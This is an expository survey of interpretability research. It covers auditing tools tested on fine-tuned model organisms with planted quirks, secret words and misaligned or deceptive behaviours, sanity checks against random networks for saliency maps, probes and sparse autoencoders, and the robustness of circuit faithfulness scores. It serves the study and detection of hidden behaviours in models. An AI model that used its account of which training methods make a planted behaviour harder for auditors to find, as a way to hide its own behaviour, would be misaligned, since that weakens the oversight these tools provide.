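Why might some organisms be so easy to read? Most come from narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers take a finished model and train it further on examples that all concern one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such organisms, in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five token positions they computed an average difference:

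δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

Here h is the residual stream in the middle layer. When Minder and colleagues converted δ into the tokens it promotes, 20 to 80% of the top tokens concerned the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was about other things. If fine-tuning on false facts about cakes had changed only how the model handles cakes, δ should have contained little about them. Minder and colleagues also added δ to the activations while an organism answered unrelated prompts. A request for a joke about a barista and a physicist then produced a cake-baking method.

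An AI agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject for 91% of organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activations.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can predict them better by adding a constant "cake" signal to its activations, whatever the input. To test this, they reset the organism's activations along δ and left the rest alone:

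h_new = h_tuned + ((h_original − h_tuned) · u) u

where u is δ scaled to length 1. The organism's prediction error rose on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so the signal was useful there. On ordinary web text, the error fell in two of the three, so the signal was doing harm. (The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much in fine-tuning that resetting almost any direction disrupted it.) When the team looked at broad chat training, by contrast, they found little or no readable trace.

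### Why the same behaviour can be harder to find elsewhere

Suppose a company's chatbot flatters its users, and researchers train a model organism to flatter them equally often, using thousands of transcripts that all contain flattery. Shifting the organism's activations towards praise on every input makes those transcripts easier to predict, so training produces such a shift. A tool then compares the organism with the model before fine-tuning, running both on random web text. Fine-tuning changed little else, so the shift accounts for most of the difference, and the tool returns words of praise.

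The chatbot may have learned its habit from human ratings that slightly favoured flattering answers, scattered among millions of ratings of answers about code, medicine and travel. A constant shift towards praise would make many of those answers worse, so training is unlikely to produce one. The tool's success on the organism depended on such a shift. The chatbot's habit may appear in its activations only when a user shares work, in which case random web text would not bring it out. Even when the habit does appear, a comparison with an earlier model mixes it with everything else that training changed. The tool may then return words about some other change, which could look as sensible as the words of praise did.

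Some evidence for this comes from diluting the training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one piece of web text for every document about the planted facts, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of those facts. But some models, most clearly a Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, so the behaviour may have been harder to find partly because it was weaker.

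### The model organism lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by matching the strength of the behaviour. They planted three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The current version of the study has 61 organisms built on two models with about a billion parameters each; the first version had 54.

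The team used seven training methods. Six were ordinary fine-tuning on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. For the seventh, they repeated the original preference-training stage of one model, OLMo 2, but altered some of the data to favour the quirk. This integrated method is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident. The team tuned the training so that organisms with the same quirk expressed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points of the integrated version.

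Large differences remained. The integrated organisms were the hardest or second hardest to read in essentially every comparison that used activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) or steering. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. A tool's score on one organism was therefore a poor predictor of its score on another organism with the same quirk.

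Dilution hid quirks less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two cases and clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Random variation in training probably does not explain such differences, because the scores hardly changed when Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake organisms with the examples in a different order. They did not repeat this check for the other quirks.

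Distillation had the largest effect. The team trained a fresh model on answers written by an organism that used the other base model, until the student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these students, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained organisms. For students of organisms trained with DPO, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that itself affects the activations. A student learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so its activations would not show that effect.

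Most of the strong results also required the original model for comparison. Auditors of a commercial model often have no suitable original, and without one the tools generally did worse.

### When planting damages the model

Unrealistic organisms are not always too easy. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined a released set of organisms that follow a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Training to output a single word had damaged these models. Their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and some could no longer explain a decision at all.

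Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of these organisms with DPO and tested how well an AI agent could work out the rule using various tools, including the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into the tokens it favours. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Among 19 organisms built with the recipes from the *Lottery* study, the correlation between general knowledge and the logit lens's score was 0.76. So damage can hide a behaviour from a tool, just as a constant signal can expose it, but the evidence is correlational and the clearest results concern one tool.

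*Your model organisms might be fried* raises the same worry about incidental damage. One remedy that Wang, Bau and Wallace propose is to average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_organism

The mixture is the organism at q = 1 and the original model at q = 0. A value in between can restore most of the lost ability but may weaken the planted behaviour. Researchers can choose a mixture that still behaves as intended and check its chat quality, knowledge and activations before using it to judge a tool.

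### Tools that put activations into words

Planted secrets are especially useful for testing tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Such a tool might reconstruct the text the model is reading and answer from that, which is known as text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes the tools hard to evaluate. Using a secret that is stored in the weights and never appears in the prompt avoids much of this problem.

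In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used 20 organisms that play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They trained the oracle only on the original model's activations and applied it to the organisms without refitting, so the experiment also tested whether the tool transfers. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Most of the organisms' training data was general chat, which should have weakened any constant trace. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the oracle often guesses wrongly and was never trained to express doubt.

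*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a stronger control. It reused the describing half of a natural language autoencoder, again without refitting, on 12 Taboo organisms. The descriptions named an organism's own secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions, and another organism's word at no more than 2.8%. Organisms with the same base model received identical prompts, so text inversion cannot explain the difference.

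That control matters because these tools repeat some words regardless of which model they are describing. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions mentioned "book" for every organism, which inflated the score of the one whose secret word was "book". Dispositions were much harder to find than words in the same work. For organisms with misaligned behaviour, the descriptions contained so much recurring boilerplate that the agent reading them took it for the main signal, and its final hypothesis rarely mentioned the misalignment.

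Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, on the model organism from the original auditing game, agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. The agents with autoencoders could find it without the organism's training data, which earlier agents had needed.

### The case for model organisms

In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, the organiser of a project to build deceptive model organisms judged them "too toy" for results from them to transfer even to current leading models. The organisms in the *Lottery* study are small, their quirks are harmless, and the study's integrated method alters only one stage of training. A behaviour that emerged gradually from the earliest stages might look different.

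Still, without planted behaviours it would be hard to measure how often a tool misses something, because nobody has a list of the hidden behaviours in a commercial model. Organisms also exposed the weaknesses described above, including false confessions and favourite words. Many of the problems come from relying on one training method, and using several can reduce them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms made in many ways, including distilled ones, and matched for how strongly they show the behaviour. If a tool works on all of them, its success at least does not depend on the quirks of a single training method.

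Some evidence also comes from behaviour that nobody planted. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors now commonly use these tools on models before release. During one such audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. The auditors had already noticed the odd replies and used the tool to help find a cause, whereas investigators in an auditing game also have to discover the behaviour.

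## Do the methods give different answers for an untrained network?

Several widely used methods give much the same answer for an untrained network as for a trained one. Guided Backpropagation, which highlights the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, produces almost the same picture when the classifier's weights are random. Standard scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are often about as high on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. Other methods give different answers for the two, and sometimes a finer measurement shows a difference that the usual score misses.

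A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any result a method gives for it must come from the input, the architecture or the method itself. If the method gives the same result for a trained network, that result is not evidence of learned computation. Researchers can run this check on almost any network because it doesn't require a planted circuit or behaviour.

A random network's activations still differ from one word or image to the next, and they often keep much of the information in the input. Some similarity between a method's results on the trained and untrained networks is therefore legitimate, and most disputes about these tests are about how much.

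### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map is an attribution method's output for an image: one score per pixel, displayed as a picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several ways of making one:

- The gradient map scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image.
- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does something similar, but averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one.
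- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU, the nonlinear function in these networks.
- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

In their weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained classifier's weights one block at a time, starting from the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random.

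Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar. But when the team included the sign of each score, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

A linear model shows where the outline comes from. Suppose the network computes

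f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient map is (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights. The gradient × input map is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the first pixel is black, x₁ is zero, so its score is zero whatever w₁ is. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel gets a score of zero, so the digit's shape appears in the map of any network.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps differed from those of a properly trained network. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in the image, and the digit remained visible in the integrated gradients maps. An analyst could easily have mistaken those maps for explanations of a working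 classifier.

The maps that changed least also looked most like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained network. People find such maps convincing because they trace the object, although any edge detector would trace it too.

### How similar should the maps be?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task may have caused some of these failures. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only the digit. A good map should highlight the digit for the trained network, and might also do so for a random network, since there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then be similar even if the method worked perfectly.

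They treat the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests. Their corrected measure averages over tasks:

effect(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image. A method is insensitive to the network only if this effect is zero, and a difference of zero on a single task does not show that it is.

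Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the correct map was known. In one, they joined two small photographs from different groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the first group. The correct map should cover the espresso and leave out the baboon. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both produced such maps for the trained network, while their maps for a random network covered both halves. Guided Backpropagation had failed this kind of test before. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to show that the method does not always fail.

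The similarity measure can also distort the result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. For matching patches A and B of two maps, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and the second factor is tiny. A method that ignored the network and returned random noise would thus appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in ReLU networks do resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that the gradient method passed.

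Binder and colleagues compared this ranking with the results of an occlusion test. They blurred parts of an image and checked whether the classifier's output changed most where the map had high scores. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, so the two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders.

Their other objection concerns randomisation from the top down. Write the network as

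f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the lower layers, still trained, and g is the upper layers, now random. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, and an accurate map should give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in a classifier called VGG-16: a lake surface and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant after they had randomised everything above layer 12. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer left many of the 1,000 class scores close to their old values. A map that changed completely would have been wrong.

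This argument covers only networks that are partly random, so it does not explain why Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map when all the weights were random. Whatever the reason, a person cannot tell from such a map whether the network has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld accept that principle but object that the test is too weak to rank the methods that pass it.

Even conclusions about particular methods may not carry over to other kinds of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the checks on text and found that the conclusions from images did not directly transfer. They also confirmed that multiplying by the input copies the input's structure into the map, so the maps are similar whatever the network's weights are.

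### Probes that learn the task themselves

Another reason a probe can succeed on a random network is that the researcher trains the probe. With enough examples, a powerful probe can learn the answers from any activations that distinguish one word from another.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 2. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which number. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

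selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A large probe might score 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, while a small one scores 93% on parts of speech and 60% on the control task. Their selectivities would be 5 and 33 percentage points. The small probe gives better evidence about the network, despite its lower accuracy, because it is much worse at memorising.

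Selectivity does not show which part of the network supplied the information. A highly selective probe at layer 10 may depend on information that was already in the word embeddings, the vectors the network starts with. Researchers can check this by training the same probe on a network whose layers have random weights.

### A p-value from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after this study and uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant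 mechanism.

The paper's remedy is to run the method on many random networks as well as on the trained one. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

Suppose a probe scores 80% on a trained network. We randomise the weights 99 times, train a fresh probe on each random network, and find that 3 of the 99 score 80% or more. Then

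p = (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04

If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw among 100, and it would rank in the top four only 4% of the time. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so we would conclude that the score reflects something about training. Adding 1 to both counts includes the trained network among the draws, which keeps p from being zero. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is just enough to get below the threshold.

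The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. The first task used a linear probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer. This makes sense because the probe received an average of the activations over the whole text. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern, so the average can show that a review contains a word like "terrible".

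For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks. The test measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may well contain the information too. Much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. For this task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning that a linear probe could explain 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed the name. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference between them was clearly significant by the final layers. Training the layers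 therefore improved the predictions, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with location information that came from the embeddings.

The meaning of the p-value depends on how the researcher randomises the network. Replacing every weight tests whether training mattered, while keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block, rotating the activations, or using a checkpoint from partway through training, and recommends reporting the choice. Several of these options require no retraining and take little compute, even for large models.

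### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs have no obvious equivalent of a probe's accuracy, so researchers judge them by how well they reconstruct activations and how easily a language model can explain their latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether these scores depend on training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

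- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at step 0, with the weights it had before training began;
- a re-randomised model, in which noise with the same mean and variance replaced each trained weight matrix;
- a similar re-randomised model that kept its trained embeddings;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurred.

In the control, the same word is represented differently each time it occurs, so the control's latents should be impossible to explain. This tests whether the scoring procedure can give a bad score at all.

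For each SAE, the team picked 100 latents at random. Llama 3.1 70B read passages that activated each latent and wrote a short explanation of it. The same model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 means the explanation was no help.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction quality followed the same broad pattern. These results held when some of the SAEs were trained on ten times as much text, and when the dictionary size or the number of active latents changed.

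The outcome depended on model size. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that in earlier work on one-layer transformers, the same kind of score separated trained networks from random ones quite well. A researcher who had checked the score only on one-layer transformers would have had no warning that it no longer separated the two in a model with billions of parameters.

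An SAE can also be poor without getting a lower explanation score. Giving SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model a very small dictionary and only four active latents at a time made reconstruction clearly worse but left the explanation scores about the same.

### What the random latents respond to

The latents themselves differed between the trained and untrained models. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in texts about a tennis club, running shoes and medical simulators. A latent from the trained model was active on words in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", and the explanation described it as concerning economic growth and business.

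To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the passages that activate it most. The entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has p = 1 for that token and an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on eight different tokens has p = 1/8 for each and an entropy of 3 bits.

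In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise steadily across layers. It was high throughout in the control, where the latents had no consistent meaning, so high entropy alone does not show that a latent is interesting. Entropy is more useful when combined with the explanation score. The trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. In the random models, latents active on more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

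People who work with SAEs have replied that this is unsurprising, because a random network mostly yields latents for single tokens. These are the easiest to explain, since "active on the word *trainers*" predicts the latent perfectly. They therefore see the experiment as showing a weakness in the score, not in SAEs. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. But by the same reasoning, a high average score is not evidence of learned concepts, although researchers had been treating it as such.

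Why would random layers preserve such tidy latents? One possibility is that the embeddings are already sparse combinations of many directions, and that random layers leave this structure in place. Suppose an embedding is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are their directions. After multiplication by a random matrix W we have

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can still find them. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. The paper does not establish which effect matters more.

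The type of data probably also matters. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A single token of text often corresponds to a concept, whereas a chess concept such as a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the whole position. An SAE trained on a random network is therefore less likely to have a latent that matches the chess concept by chance.

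### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Before doing so, they tested SAEs on artificial activations for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

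where fᵢ is a direction, bᵢ is 1 if that feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data perfectly.

The team compared four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy.

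When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found almost none of them, even though each method explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a fairly good reconstruction. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

In real models, some features are far more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues imitated this imbalance, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Frequent features account for most of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing nearly all the rare features. That would be a serious fault in a tool meant to detect rare misbehaviour.

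The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

For real activations, the team used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, and repeated some of the work on Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The team compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

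- Frozen Decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions start random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- Frozen Encoder: the weights that determine when a latent is active are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.

Three scores measured how useful the latents were. For interpretability, one copy of a language model described a latent, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. For probing, the team chose the single latent that best separated examples of a concept from other text and trained a classifier on it. For causal editing, they replaced selected latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would make the model output that Paris is in Japan without changing its answers to other questions about Paris, such as which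 language people speak there.

The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But it was not the same version each time, as these results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma show:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
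| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No restricted version matched the fully trained SAE on every measure. Across both models, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training the whole SAE therefore usually helps, but it helps surprisingly little with the scores that researchers had taken as evidence of meaningful latents.

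Chance may account for much of the probing result. The Gemma SAEs have 73,728 latents, enough that a few will correlate with almost any concept, and the researcher then selects the one that correlates best.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in a perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is large enough to reflect substantial learning, because two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given feature, which rules out close matches but not partial ones. Their tests with a tighter limit of 0.95 are more persuasive, because the learned component can then be no longer than about 0.31,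 and the SAE still scored 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on editing.

Some of the other close results are weak evidence about SAEs of any kind. The editing score averages two things: whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first and succeed completely on the second. At layer 16 of Llama, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while a fully trained one scored 0.527. Since the trained SAE scored so close to 0.5, a random one could hardly score much lower than the trained one.

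TopK's success on artificial data also raised hopes that it might do better in practice, but on Gemma its restricted versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because if these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, they also can't show that TopK has failed to.

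Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each score separately.

### What can still be wrong after a method passes

A method that gives different answers for trained and random networks has shown only that its answers depend on training. Those answers may still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

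- Estimation error: the result would change with another random seed, dataset or setting, or the researcher made many comparisons and did not correct for their number.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher uses a linear probe for something the network encodes nonlinearly.
- Non-identifiability: underspecification or overdetermination leaves several explanations that fit equally well.
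- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for instance by showing that a probe can decode a concept and concluding that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error. Random networks help with much of the mismatch problem, because they show how much a probe can decode when the network has computed nothing of interest. Some of the problem remains, because a trained network may not use the information that training made available. Comparing with random networks also doesn't show whether a result is stable. An SAE could beat every random baseline and still learn different latents when trained from another seed, or probes trained on its latents could fail on new data.

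Non-identifiability is harder to deal with. The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Suppose we look for a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B both reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help us choose, because the two are the same size and play identical roles. Both would also look far better than circuits from random networks, so either would have a very low p-value.

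We can tell which circuit is right with a different experiment, in which we feed in X = 0 but force A to be 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B would output 0, so that circuit must be incomplete. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both components. We knew which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right ones is an open problem in a large network, where backup components may take over only in some contexts.

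In causal abstraction, the researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and systematically makes the same kind of swaps that Gupta and colleagues used in training. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is a stricter test than reproducing the output, and one might expect random networks to fail it.

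The methods do not necessarily give different answers for an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. These methods match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. If the researcher allows a sufficiently complicated matching, accuracy can be high even though the network does not implement the algorithm, much as a powerful probe can learn labels that the network never represented. Two incompatible algorithms can also both achieve high accuracy on the same network. A researcher who reports a good match should therefore test random networks and rival algorithms with an equally flexible matching, and report how much worse they do.

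## Does a higher faithfulness score mean a better circuit?

A higher faithfulness score does not reliably mean a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods. Depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well had the higher score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. In most of those pairs the higher-scoring circuit was only slightly worse, but when the score was computed in other ways, it was sometimes much worse.

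Few networks have a planted circuit to compare against, so researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between candidate circuits. Some discovery methods search for the circuit that maximises the score.

### Two formulas and three ablations

To measure faithfulness, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it and compare the output with the full model's. One formula compares logit differences:

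logit difference recovered = (C_right − C_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong) × 100%

C and M are the logits of the circuit and the full model. If the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit recovers 75% of the model's logit difference. This percentage can exceed 100%, for instance when the circuit leaves out heads that push the model away from the right answer.

The other formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of output probabilities:

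KL = Σ_y p_M(y) · ln [p_M(y) / p_C(y)]

faithfulness = −(average KL over prompts)

A perfect circuit scores 0 and all others score worse. The two formulas can rank circuits differently. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. A circuit that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has a KL of 0.12 and recovers 39% of the logit difference. A circuit that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a slightly worse KL of 0.14 but recovers 209% of the difference.

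Either formula also needs a value to put in place of each ablated activation:

- Resampling uses the activation from a run on another prompt.
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of prompts.
- Zero ablation uses zeros.

Resampling and mean ablation delete information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant, while zero ablation deletes both. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, one constant is that every prompt calls for a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should only include the mechanism that selects which name.

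In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found that two ways of intervening on the same neurons gave very different results. He selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 between questions. The model needed this steady activation, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular capital.

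### The same circuit with different scores

The IOI circuit's original score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time, and the score changed each time. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, with a median well over 100%. Using resampling instead of mean ablation lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of particular ones. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

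The faithfulness score also depends on whether you average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the score is 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real IOI prompts, the second method gave substantially higher scores. The percentages for individual prompts also varied so widely that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

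Miller and colleagues also found that no two of the seven published studies they examined used the same procedure, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

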